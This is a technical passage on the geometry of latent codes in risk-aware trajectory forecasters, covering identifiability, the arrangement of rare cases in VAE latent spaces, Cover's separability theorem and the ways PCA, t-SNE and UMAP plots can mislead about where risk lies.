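Khemakhem and colleagues escape the ambiguity by adding an observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of a recording, which changes the distribution of the codes. Writing $y$ for the output, their model is $y=f(z)+\varepsilon$ with a prior $p(z\mid u)$. The main theorem makes four assumptions:

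- Given $u$, the coordinates of $z$ are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, with parameters that depend on $u$.
- Different codes always give different values of $f(z)$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$ and has a characteristic function that is almost never zero, which is true of Gaussian noise.
- The statistics $T$ that define the family, such as $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ for a Gaussian, are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
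- With $n$ coordinates and $k$ statistics for each, there are $nk+1$ values of $u$ whose parameters differ in enough directions to make an $nk\times nk$ matrix of differences invertible.

Any two models that fit the data equally well then have codes whose statistics agree up to a linear map and a constant shift. If $k$ is at least 2 and further smoothness conditions hold, each learned coordinate corresponds to one true coordinate, though the coordinates' order and scale remain unknown. For Gaussians whose means and variances both change with $u$, the theorem needs 5 suitable values of $u$ for two coordinates and 33 for sixteen.

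A two-dimensional example shows why it works. Suppose that pace varies more than heading among adults, but less than heading among children. In the true coordinates, the adults' codes form an ellipse stretched along the pace axis, and the children's codes form one stretched along the heading axis. A 45-degree rotation tilts both ellipses, so the coordinates become correlated within each group, which the model forbids. If age changed only the means and each group's codes formed a round cloud, a rotation would be undetectable. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity returns in that case.

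In RAP's forecaster, as in models of this kind, the pedestrian's past determines a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. But the theorem requires outputs to depend on the code alone, and RAP's decoder also receives the past. A decoder with that information can undo a different rotation in each scene, so the theorem does not guarantee that a coordinate for pace in one crossing still represents pace in the next. This makes the reversal of costs between crossings harder to deal with, because the axis may change in meaning as well as in sign.

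Independence given $u$ is also a strong assumption. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that such a prior can't capture dependencies between coordinates. People who walk fast, for example, may well also walk straighter. On artificial data built to meet the assumptions, with five hidden sources and 40 values of $u$, Khemakhem and colleagues obtained a mean correlation above 0.95 between learned and true coordinates. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentangling failed on the same data. Their guarantee for training assumes unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the best parameters. They originally claimed the result for discrete data too, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

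### What a change of coordinates preserves

Let $z'=h(z)$ be any invertible change of coordinates, with a decoder that first applies $h^{-1}$. The new cost map is $C'(z')=C(h^{-1}(z'))$, so each path's new code has the same cost as its old one. If the distribution over codes is transformed by $h$ too, the distribution of costs stays the same, and so do its mean and CVaR. The KL divergence between two distributions over codes is also unchanged when both are transformed. The exact solution of RAP's optimisation, before the restriction to Gaussians, therefore describes the same set of futures in any coordinate system.

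The direction in which cost rises fastest depends on the units of the latent coordinates. For example, $C=z_1+z_2$ rises fastest at 45 degrees to the first axis. If the second coordinate is measured in units a tenth as large, so that $z'_2=10z_2$, the cost becomes $z'_1+0.1z'_2$ and rises fastest about 6 degrees from the first axis, because a unit step along the second axis now adds 0.1 to the cost instead of 1. Moving between two given codes still changes the cost by the same amount, since both codes decode to the same paths as before, but the length of that move and its angle to other moves depend on the coordinates.

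Requiring a standard normal prior rules out this stretch but still allows rotations and the twisting map. Rotations preserve lengths and the angles between directions, but change every angle to an axis. The twisting map does not preserve lengths or angles between codes at different distances from the centre. An engineer can compare two models by the costs of their samples, but not by the angle between risk and the first axis, even if it is 20 degrees in both.

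### How training arranges common and rare cases

Training does settle on some arrangement, and Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, works out what it should be in a simplified case. The data in this manuscript consist of a few classes, each with one typical image, or prototype. The encoder gives each class a Gaussian cloud of codes, and the decoder returns the best possible image at every point, which is a blend of prototypes wherever clouds overlap. Reconstruction error pushes the clouds apart to avoid blends, and the KL term rewards broad clouds and holds the whole arrangement near the centre. For two classes with prototypes $a_1$ and $a_2$, noise variance $\sigma_x^2$ and KL weight $\beta$, the balance depends on

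$$R=\frac{\|a_1-a_2\|^2}{8\beta\sigma_x^2}.$$

Changing the scale of the latent space leaves reconstruction unchanged, because the decoder can compensate, and alters only the KL term. An ideally trained model therefore chooses the scale at which the codes have mean 0 and variance 1, however much or little the images differ. With two equally common classes at $\pm m$ and clouds of width $s$, this means that $m^2+s^2=1$. The ratio $k=m^2/s^2$ grows only logarithmically when the classes are well separated:

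$$k\approx 2\ln R+\ln k+\ln\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

At $R=10$, $k$ is about 7 and the two centres are 1.87 apart. If the images differ ten times as much, $R$ rises to 1,000 and $k$ to about 17, but the centres are only 1.94 apart. Making the difference between the images ten times larger therefore adds only 4 percent to the latent distance, or 56 percent if the distance is measured in cloud widths. Kalinin concludes that latent distance is not a calibrated measure of how different two images are. By the same reasoning, a code twice as far from the safe cases need not be twice as dangerous.

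A class's frequency also affects where its codes lie. Since the average code must be at zero, a class with 5 percent of the data sits 19 times as far from the centre as the class with the other 95 percent, and its cloud of codes is also narrower. At $R=1{,}000$ it receives only 0.2 percent of the prior's probability. If that class were collisions with a cost of 1, and everything else had a cost of 0, the CVaR at level 0.95 would be 1 in the data but 0.04 when estimated from codes drawn from the prior.

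A rare class may not get its own region. Kalinin measures the penalty for mixing two classes by $\chi=4R$. For a class with 1 percent of the data, a separate region gives a lower loss once $\chi$ exceeds about 7.5, but the mixed arrangement remains a local optimum until $\chi$ is about 50. Between those values, the starting point of training can determine whether the model represents the rare class separately. A rare class that resembles a blend of two common ones may also end up in the boundary between them, without being the most likely class at any point.

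The theory also accounts for axes that look meaningful. Encoders usually return a variance for each coordinate and no correlations, which breaks the rotational symmetry. In two dimensions, a boundary between classes at 45 degrees to the axes adds at most $\tfrac12\ln 2\approx0.35$ to the loss compared with a boundary parallel to an axis. Classes may therefore line up along an axis, but members of the same class can also vary along it, so alignment does not show that the axis represents a single factor.

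These results come from a model with one image per class, and Kalinin's trained networks match them only partly. With stronger regularisation, the centres of two classes of handwritten digits moved together as expected, but the measured transition between them narrowed, although the theory predicts that it widens. A likely reason is that the measurement used only the centre of each image's distribution and ignored its width. Pedestrian futures also vary more continuously than digits do, so the numbers matter less here than the possibility that rare outcomes get less of the prior than their share of the data.

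### The centre of a large latent space is nearly empty

A two-dimensional cost map usually covers the area around the centre, and with a standard normal prior this is where the codes are. The squared distance of a code from the centre follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions the share of codes within distance 2 is

$$P(\|z\|\le 2)=1-e^{-2}\approx 0.865.$$

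In sixteen dimensions, the size of RAP's Waymo model, it is

$$P(\|z\|\le 2)=1-e^{-2}\sum_{j=0}^{7}\frac{2^j}{j!}\approx 0.0011.$$

About 86 percent of codes lie within distance 2 of the centre in two dimensions, but only about 0.1 percent do in sixteen. The density is still highest at the centre, but the volume there is tiny, so 95 percent of sixteen-dimensional codes lie between 2.6 and 5.4 from the centre. In 500 dimensions, nearly all codes lie between 21 and 24 from it. If the encoder gives each coordinate its own mean and variance, the same figures hold when each coordinate is measured from its mean in standard deviations.

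Suppose an engineer sets fourteen of sixteen coordinates to zero and maps the cost over the other two, out to distance 2. Every code on the map belongs to that central 0.1 percent. Extending the map to distance 4 doesn't help much. The code $(4,0,\ldots,0)$ is at a typical distance from the centre, but a given coordinate is that large in only about one draw in 16,000. The two mapped coordinates also account for all of a code's squared length, compared with an eighth on average in a random draw. The chance that the other fourteen are all within half a unit of zero is about 1.5 in a million.

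The decoder is trained on few such codes, and its output there may resemble nothing in the data. In a two-dimensional example, Kalinin trained a model on rotated images of single digits. The codes formed a ring, and the middle of the ring decoded to an average over all rotations. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the centre might likewise decode to the average of her two paces, with a cost that is a poor guide to the cost of either. Setting the fourteen coordinates to those of a code drawn from the prior avoids the empty centre, but the map then covers only the area around that code.

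### Counting the labellings that a plane can separate

High dimension also makes it easy to find a plane with all the safe codes on one side and all the dangerous ones on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how easy, in a result that researchers usually cite from his journal article of 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each a label, safe or dangerous. There are $2^N$ ways to do this. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of labellings that some plane through the origin separates perfectly is

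$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

(In more than three dimensions the "plane" is a hyperplane, with one dimension fewer than the space.) Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $N$ points that some plane separates. If one of its separating planes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings of the first kind, and

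$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1).$$

In two dimensions, each new point doubles the number of possible labellings but adds only 2 that a line through the origin can separate. For 40 points, 80 of about 1.1 trillion labellings are separable, so if an engineer finds such a line that separates 40 two-dimensional codes perfectly, chance is a very poor explanation. In sixteen dimensions, chance is a reasonable explanation, because a plane through the origin can separate about 10 percent of all labellings of 40 points.

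The probability that a random labelling is separable is $C(N,d)/2^N$, which equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 points in 544 dimensions, this means at most 543 heads in 999 tosses. The expected number of heads is 499.5 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the probability is about 99.7 percent. It is exactly one half in 500 dimensions and about 0.3 percent in 456. Cover therefore defines the capacity of a plane as two points per dimension. Allowing the plane to miss the origin has the same effect as adding one dimension.

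Real codes are often in this regime. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports results for six text datasets at each of 28 network layers, and in 152 of these 168 cases a linear classifier made no errors on its training set. The labels were real, so some of the separation probably reflects what the network represents, but the classifier's training accuracy alone can't show how much. Separation also doesn't show that training the network put the information there. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), small networks with 128 units per layer and random weights had perfectly separable hidden features for a two-class problem, and the features remained perfectly separable after training.

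### Held-out data, margins and flatness

A plane that perfectly separates the training points may still classify new points unreliably. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some of the planes that separate the training points put it on one side and some on the other. For planes through the origin and a labelling chosen at random from the separable ones, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$, where $N$ is the number of training points and $d$ the number of dimensions. It is 2.5 percent for 40 points in two dimensions and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000 points in 544. With ten times as many points as dimensions, it falls to about 11 percent. Cover notes that the calculation ignores any natural clustering of the categories and the tendency of training methods to place the plane midway between them, both of which help with real labels.

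The engineer therefore has to score the plane on cases that were not used to choose it. If the labels are random, its expected accuracy on those cases is 50 percent, however well it did in training. With 200 held-out cases, half of them dangerous, chance results will mostly fall between 43 and 57 percent, so 58 percent would be weak evidence and 80 percent strong. Anyone who tries many layers or directions and reports the best held-out score needs another set of cases for the final test. Refitting with shuffled labels, as in the check Belinkov describes, shows how accurate the procedure can be by chance.

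The held-out cases must also be independent of the training cases. Suppose that 100 drives supply 50,000 camera frames, and that every frame of a drive has the same label. A plane may then separate the frames by accident, even though there would be far too many for this if each were labelled independently. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends Cover's count from points to whole sets of points that share a label. If each of $P$ sets fills an unbounded flat region of $D$ dimensions, the number of separable labellings is $C(P,\,d-PD)$, and for sets of limited size it is at least that. With 100 drives, four dimensions each and a 544-dimensional code, $d-PD$ is 144. This exceeds the number of drives, so a plane can separate every possible labelling of them. Whole drives have to be held out, because randomly held-out frames would come from drives that the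 classifier had already seen, and it could get a high score even with meaningless labels.

Regularisation reduces accidental separation by demanding more of the plane. A penalty on large weights discourages planes that pass very close to the training points, because only large weights can turn a small gap into a confident answer. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) describes Gardner's theory, which gives the capacity when every point must be at least a margin $\kappa$ from the plane. For random Gaussian points in many dimensions, the number of points per dimension is

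$$\alpha(\kappa)=\frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\varphi(\kappa)}.$$

At $\kappa=0$, the limit is Cover's 2 points per dimension. With a required margin of one standard deviation, it is 0.52. In 544 dimensions, the limit therefore falls from 1,088 points to about 283, and a hyperplane would almost certainly fail to separate 1,000 randomly labelled points with that margin.

Even with a strong penalty, training accuracy is unreliable. When the penalty is very strong, a ridge classifier uses only the difference between the average dangerous code and the average safe one. With $N$ random Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions and random labels, it classifies about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/N})$ of its training points correctly, because each point has shifted its own class's average slightly towards itself. For 1,000 points in 544 dimensions this is 77 percent, compared with 50 percent on new points.

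Low intrinsic dimension can help more. If the 544-dimensional codes all lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace, Cover's formula applies with 20 in place of 544, and accidental separation of 1,000 points becomes practically impossible. Codes that lie in several subspaces need a separate analysis. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives an example with two subspaces in which no set of $N$ points is in general position, so Cover's formula does not apply.

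The saving depends on the codes lying in a flat subspace. Points on the curve $(1,t,t^2,\ldots,t^{d-1})$ vary in only one way, but any $d$ of them are linearly independent, so a plane can separate as many labellings of them as it could for points scattered through the whole space. A little noise in the other 524 directions has a similar effect on flat codes because it puts them back in general position. The separating plane then relies on tiny differences and needs very large weights, which a ridge penalty would rule out. An engineer relying on low dimension should therefore check how much the codes vary in each direction and also use a penalty.

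## Projecting larger latent spaces to two dimensions

Engineers usually view codes with 16 or 500 coordinates by projecting them to two dimensions. Each code becomes one point, coloured by whether it came from a safe or an unsafe case. Without knowing how the method placed the points, a reader can't infer a dangerous region in the latent space from separate patches of colour, or the absence of one from mixed colours. The three common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP.

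### PCA keeps the directions with the most variance

PCA looks for the flat plane on which the codes are most spread out:

1. Subtract the average code $\bar z$ from every code.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. The eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the codes in its direction.
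4. Take the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $V$, and plot each code at $V^\top(z-\bar z)$.

The same plane minimises the average squared distance between the codes and their shadows on it,

$$\min_{V^\top V=I}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\|(z_i-\bar z)-VV^\top(z_i-\bar z)\big\|^2 .$$

Dropping coordinates can shorten the distance between two codes but never lengthen it, so points that are far apart on a PCA plot come from codes at least that far apart. PCA does not preserve neighbourhoods, however. Overlapping points may come from codes that are far apart, because codes that differ only in the dropped directions land in the same place. The width of a cluster on the plot is its true width in the two plotted directions.

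The plane depends on the units of the coordinates, as does the direction in which cost rises fastest. Measuring a coordinate in units a tenth as large multiplies its variance by a hundred, which may turn the plane towards that coordinate's axis.

### t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours together

The full name of t-SNE is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It gives up on preserving distances and tries to keep each code's neighbours nearby. It begins by converting distances from code $i$ into probabilities,

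$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)} .$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from code to code. The algorithm adjusts it until every code has the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the user sets and that practitioners call the perplexity. Averaging $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$ and dividing by the number of codes gives a symmetric similarity $p_{ij}$. The algorithm then puts a point $m_i$ on the page for each code and computes similarities there with a different formula,

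$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|m_i-m_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|m_k-m_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

Finally, it moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The divergence is large when neighbouring codes are placed far apart, and much smaller when unrelated codes are placed close together.

The adjustable width removes information about cluster size. Suppose one cluster is an exact copy of another, enlarged ten times, and the two are far apart. The widths in the larger cluster are also ten times as large, so the probabilities within the two clusters are identical and give t-SNE no basis for drawing them at different sizes. Information about the distance between the clusters is lost as well. Once they are many widths apart, the similarities between their points are practically zero, and moving the clusters ten times further apart changes nothing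 that the algorithm uses.

The formulas also tend to widen gaps. The similarity on the page falls off more slowly with distance than the one in latent space, so a moderately dissimilar pair has to be placed far apart to match. If the page reproduced similarities exactly, relative to those of two identical codes, a pair $d$ widths apart in latent space would need a distance of

$$r=\sqrt{e^{d^2/2}-1}$$

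on the page. This is 0.81 for one width, 2.53 for two and 9.43 for three, so tripling the latent distance makes the distance on the page almost twelve times as large. A real map can't match every pair, but the same pressure turns thinly populated areas into blank space. A continuous range of hazards with a few sparse stretches may therefore look like separate islands.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a network of neighbours. For each code it finds the $k$ nearest others and gives the link to neighbour $j$ the weight

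$$w_{j\mid i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ \|z_i-z_j\|-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ makes the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. It combines the two directions of a link into $w_{ij}=w_{j\mid i}+w_{i\mid j}-w_{j\mid i}w_{i\mid j}$. The similarity of two points on the page is $q_{ij}=1/(1+a\|m_i-m_j\|^{2b})$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on how tightly the user lets points pack. UMAP then reduces the cross-entropy

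$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

The second term in the sum keeps unlinked codes apart, but the weight is zero for every unlinked pair, whether the codes are 5 units apart or 500. The arrangement of the clusters on the page therefore depends largely on where the points started, although people sometimes credit UMAP with preserving global structure because of the second term. The sizes of the clusters are unreliable for the same reason as in t-SNE.

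UMAP and t-SNE can both misplace rare cases, which is a particular problem for safety. In UMAP, the link to the nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however distant that neighbour is. Suppose $k$ is 15 and three collision codes lie close together, far from everything else. The neighbours of each are the other two collision codes and thirteen safe codes, so UMAP may draw all three at the edge of a safe cluster. A perplexity of 15 in t-SNE has a similar effect. PCA might show the three codes far from the rest, but only if they lie far out in a direction that it keeps.

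### Risk in a direction with little variance

A plot can completely hide a hazard, as a simple example shows. Suppose a forecaster has sixteen independent latent coordinates. Fifteen have variance 1 and are unrelated to danger. On the sixteenth, safe codes are centred at 0.3 and unsafe codes at −0.3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two groups are equally common, this coordinate has variance $0.3^2+0.1^2=0.10$, which is $0.10/15.1$, or 0.7 percent, of the total.

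A threshold at zero on this coordinate is three standard deviations from either centre and misclassifies 0.13 percent of cases. But PCA ranks the coordinate last, so keeping the first fifteen components retains 99.3 percent of the variance and discards the only information that separates safe from unsafe. A two-dimensional plot retains 13 percent of the variance and shows one round cloud with the colours mixed.

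If only 1 percent of codes are unsafe, the coordinate's share falls to 0.09 percent, because rare cases add little to the variance. Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 is of limited help, because all sixteen directions then have equal variance and PCA's choice of two depends on random variation in the sample.

t-SNE and UMAP don't solve the problem either, because both start from distances over all sixteen coordinates. The average squared distance is 30.02 between two codes of the same kind and 30.38 between two of different kinds, with a standard deviation across pairs of about 11. By a rough calculation, a code's nearest neighbour among 1,000 codes is of the same kind less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so even a map that preserved these neighbourhoods perfectly would show the two kinds mixed together.

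The hazard is easy to find in this example, though, because it lies in the direction with the *smallest* variance. An engineer who plots all sixteen components in eight pairs will see two distinct bands in the last plot. In a space with 500 coordinates, the hazard may be spread over dozens of minor components, each of which shows very little. A classifier that uses all the coordinates is therefore a better way to look for it.

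*The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) gives a general theorem about this problem. The theorem assumes that the coordinates along the principal components are independent and that the label is a function only of the ones PCA drops. The retained components are then independent of the label. Whatever their values, the probability of each class stays at its overall rate, so the classifier with the lowest expected cost always gives the same answer. If 99 percent of cases are safe, that answer can be right 99 percent of the time and miss every failure.

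The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions confine the label to coordinates that have no connection with the retained ones. The theorem establishes that the share of variance retained guarantees nothing about risk, but not how often this problem occurs in real data. In the sixteen-coordinate case, if the values of the hidden coordinate were a hundred times smaller, fifteen components would keep more than 99.9999 percent of the variance, the figure in the subtitle of Tembine's paper, and a threshold on the dropped component would be as accurate as before.

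The theorem's independence assumption is essential, as one of Tembine's own examples shows. Safe cases lie at $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$, each with probability 0.49, and the rare class lies at $(0,1)$ with probability 0.02. PCA keeps the first coordinate, which has 99.98 percent of the variance. Tembine concludes that the rare class is lost because no single threshold isolates it. However, a person looking at the plot would spot the rare class at once, because it is alone at zero and all the safe cases are at 10 and −10. A rule that flags everything between −5 and 5 makes no mistakes. The theorem does not apply to this example because the two coordinates are not independent.

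In a simulation that does satisfy the assumptions, Tembine generated 10,000 cases with twenty independent coordinates and marked a case as rare if the sum of its fifteen lowest-variance coordinates was in the top 1 percent. The first five principal components kept 95.2 percent of the variance. A logistic regression on them had an AUC of 0.51, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rare case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen common one. Its accuracy was 99.0 percent, the same as always answering "common". A projection fitted to the cost of the classifier's errors kept only 41.6 percent of the variance but had an AUC of 0.99.

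The gap was smaller on real data, which had not been constructed to make the label depend on minor components. On 18,398 sensor records from a paper-making process, 124 of them with a break in the sheet, the AUC was 0.53 after PCA and 0.86 after the cost-based projection. For loan defaults, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.84, so PCA kept some information about default. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses all the original features, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from information that PCA discarded and how much from using the labels to choose the other projection.

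### When the main variation is about something else

In trained models, the largest differences between codes often have a mundane explanation. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares COCONUT and CODI, two ways of training a language model to work through a problem in a series of latent vectors instead of written steps. Both models were based on a small GPT-2 with 768 latent coordinates. Each produced six vectors for each of 8,792 school mathematics problems, giving 52,752 points to plot.

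PCA separated early steps from late ones, along the second component for COCONUT and the first for CODI. The average paths of COCONUT's correct and incorrect runs nearly coincided, and Duraipandian and colleagues concluded that linear PCA could not separate them. The t-SNE plots hardly distinguished correct from incorrect runs for either model.

This is unsurprising, because every run goes through the same six steps, whatever its answer. The vectors therefore differ greatly from step to step in a way that all runs share, and the two plotted dimensions can capture that variation instead of what distinguishes good runs from bad ones. Subtracting each step's average vector before running PCA would remove the shared variation, as would making a separate plot for each step. The same applies to a driving model whose codes differ mainly by road type or speed.

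The vectors may still contain information about correctness even though the two paths overlap. Duraipandian and colleagues calculated their numerical measures from all 768 coordinates and used the projections only for pictures. One of these measures was how far the latent vectors shifted, relative to their length, when noise was added to the inputs. At the two lower of three noise levels, the vectors shifted further in runs with wrong answers than in runs with right ones. The models in this test had extra training that tied each latent vector to a written step, and the measurement requires running the model again with noise. The result is evidence that a difference can exist in the full space, but not that an engineer could read it from a single vector.

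### Pictures that suggest too much

In the same study, two projections of COCONUT's vectors support opposite interpretations. In the t-SNE plot, the vectors of the last step form a separate cluster, while those of the first are scattered around the edge. Duraipandian and colleagues take this to mean that the early steps explore broadly and the late steps commit to a small region. They also used dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear rule that maps each vector to the next and plots the main patterns of change. In that plot, the vectors start near the centre and spread outwards by the last step, which the researchers describe as expansion.

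An island in a t-SNE plot shows that the last vectors are neighbours of one another. It doesn't show how tightly they are packed, because t-SNE adjusts its kernel widths to the local density. The average distance between vectors of the same step, computed in all 768 coordinates, would measure how tightly each step's vectors are packed.

The projection also depends on its settings. Duraipandian and colleagues used a perplexity of 5 for t-SNE and five neighbours for UMAP, so the position of each of the 52,752 points depended mainly on a few others. Small values like these show fine detail, but they can also make chance clusters look like separate groups. Larger values smooth out those clusters, but may merge a small group of genuine failures with the points around it. No setting is correct for every dataset, so researchers can choose the one that gives the clearest picture.

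The chance of a misleading result grows with the number of plots tried. If a plot had a 5 percent chance of looking well separated by accident, the best of twenty independent plots would look that way 64 percent of the time. Plots of the same codes are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best plot can't correct for the selection. Poels and colleagues had a version of this problem when they chose their plasma model partly for how clearly its plane separated disruption risk.

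Using the labels to choose the projection has a stronger effect, for the same reason that the ridge classifier did well on randomly labelled training points. Suppose an engineer takes 100 codes of random noise, each with 192 coordinates and a random label, and plots them along the line joining the two group averages. The plot shows two clouds, with only about 8 percent of the points on the wrong side. New codes plotted on the same line would fall on either side regardless of their label. PCA and ordinary t-SNE and UMAP avoid this error because they place the points without using the labels, but UMAP's supervised mode doesn't.

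An accurate plot can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an engineer encodes recorded drives, labels each one by whether its path crosses the centre line, and finds that the two groups occupy different parts of a UMAP plot. The label is a simple function of the path, so it was bound to be recoverable from the codes, just as the cost of a decoded path is. The plot confirms that training worked, and perhaps that crossing the line changes the code a lot. It would be stronger evidence about danger if the label came from outside the path, such as from whether the driver later reported a near miss.

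### A projected path over a sliced background

A projection and a slice can share a page and still refer to different parts of the latent space. With $V$ as before, a projection takes a real code $z$ and plots $V^\top(z-\bar z)$, whatever its other coordinates are. A slice goes the other way, from a position $q$ on the page to an artificial code,

$$z(q)=\bar z+Vq,$$

in which all the omitted components have their average values. Decoding such codes over a grid gives a cost map of the slice. In sixteen dimensions real codes are rarely near the slice, as the earlier calculation of distances from the centre showed, but their projections cover the same area of the page.

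Plotting projected codes over a sliced cost map can therefore mislead readers. In the sixteen-coordinate example, the slice holds the hidden coordinate at zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where almost no real code lies. The background would have the same borderline value everywhere, even though a threshold on the hidden coordinate classifies nearly every real code correctly.

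Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, made and checked a plot of this kind. They study networks that solve mazes by repeatedly updating a latent state, and wanted to see why the proposed solution sometimes keeps changing. They ran an existing model, EqR, for 512 updates on one maze. The part of its state that determines the answer has 115,200 numbers, 128 for each of 900 cells. They fitted PCA to the 513 states, including the starting one, and plotted the path on the first two components. The path stays in a bounded area and repeatedly traces a loop.

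Inui and colleagues coloured the background behind the path to show whether the model would solve the maze from each location. To get the colours, they set the omitted components to their averages and decoded a grid of 400 by 260 artificial states. The path appears to pass back and forth between correct and incorrect regions, but they point out that the omitted components can change the answer at any location. They therefore also decoded every actual state on the path, and the answers did alternate repeatedly between right and wrong. This confirms that the real path visits both kinds of region, but the shape of the plotted boundary still depends on the values at which the omitted components were fixed.

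The two plotted components account for 77.0 percent of the variance, but this is weak evidence of a simple, nearly flat motion because a random walk would give almost the same figure. In a space with very many dimensions, component $k$ of a long random walk accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second, or 76 percent together. The walk's projection is also a smooth curve, close to a single parabolic arc. A loop that the path retraces many times is better evidence of structure than the percentage, because a random walk would not produce one.

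The plot helps readers understand the behaviour, but it covers only one maze. To find out how common the behaviour is, Inui and colleagues used measurements that don't involve projection. They counted a state as settled if every entry changed by less than 5 percent of the largest entry in each of the last 64 updates. The original EqR model's state had not settled in 14.7 percent of 1,000 test mazes. Its proposed solution changed at least once over the last 64 depths in 83.0 percent of those cases, and practically never when the state had settled.

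### Making a plot that others can trust

The following procedure takes little more work than making the plot alone:

1. Write down where the labels come from before plotting. If they are a function of the same trajectories that the model encodes, say so in the caption.
2. Measure the separation in the full space first, for example by the accuracy of a simple classifier on drives that it has not seen. If this is no better than chance, treat any islands in the plot as unexplained.
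3. Remove large differences that are already understood, such as step number or road type. Then plot several pairs of principal components, including the last ones, with the share of variance on each axis.
4. If the labels help to choose a direction, fit it on one half of the drives and plot only the other half.
5. For t-SNE and UMAP, choose the settings before colouring the points. Show the results for a small and a large number of neighbours and for several random starts, and draw no conclusions from the sizes of clusters or the gaps between them.
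6. If the plot has a background of decoded costs, decode the real codes as well, and report the share of points whose true cost disagrees with the colour behind them.

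## Testing whether encodings separate by risk

A plot can suggest that safe and unsafe codes lie apart, but an engineer also needs to measure the separation in the full latent space and rule out chance. The choice of measure depends on what the engineer compares. A forecaster such as RAP returns a distribution over codes for each risk level a user requests, so one test is whether those distributions differ. Another is whether recorded cases that ended badly have different codes from cases that ended well. RAP could pass the first test and fail the second, because its costs come from a formula applied to decoded paths, not from recorded accidents.

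### Requested risk levels should overlap

RAP's training penalises every departure from the ordinary forecast, so neighbouring risk levels have similar distributions by design. In the linear example worked by hand earlier, with one latent coordinate, an original distribution $N(0,1)$ and a cost equal to the coordinate, the mean is 0 at level 0, 0.80 at level 0.5, 1.75 at level 0.9 and 2.06 at level 0.95, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The best possible classifier could tell codes for level 0.9 from codes for level 0.95 only 56 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for levels 0 and 0.95. Because these are the exact solutions, a separate cluster for each level would be a sign of a fault, such as a second encoder that overshoots its targets or produces too little spread.

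A better test is whether the distribution shifts steadily as the level rises. An engineer can request levels 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 in each of a few hundred scenes, record the mean code and the mean decoded cost, and count the scenes in which the cost rises from each level to the next. If the level had no effect, noise would produce that order in one scene in 120. A significance test between two levels adds little, because the encoder outputs the means and variances directly, and any difference between the two distributions becomes significant with enough samples.

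Results for RAP's simulated crossing fit this pattern. Nishimura and colleagues measured the distance between the end of a single forecast path and the end of the recorded one. The average distance was 0.80 at levels 0 and 0.3, 0.82 at 0.5, 0.91 at 0.8, 1.05 at 0.95 and 1.11 at 1, so the forecasts moved gradually away from what the pedestrians did as the level rose. These are averages over many scenes, so the forecast could still move unevenly within a single scene.

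### Measuring the difference between two groups

Recorded cases come with outcomes instead of requested levels. Suppose that on one latent coordinate the safe cases follow $N(0,1)$ and the unsafe cases follow $N(1.5,\,0.36)$, where the second number is the variance. The KL divergence of the unsafe distribution from the safe one is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\left[\ln\frac{v_s}{v_u}+\frac{v_u+(m_u-m_s)^2}{v_s}-1\right]=\frac12\,\big[1.02+2.61-1\big]\approx 1.32\ \text{nats},$$

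where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each group, and a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Exchanging the groups gives 3.50, because many ordinary safe codes, such as −1, would be extremely improbable in the narrow unsafe group. A report of a KL divergence therefore has to include its direction.

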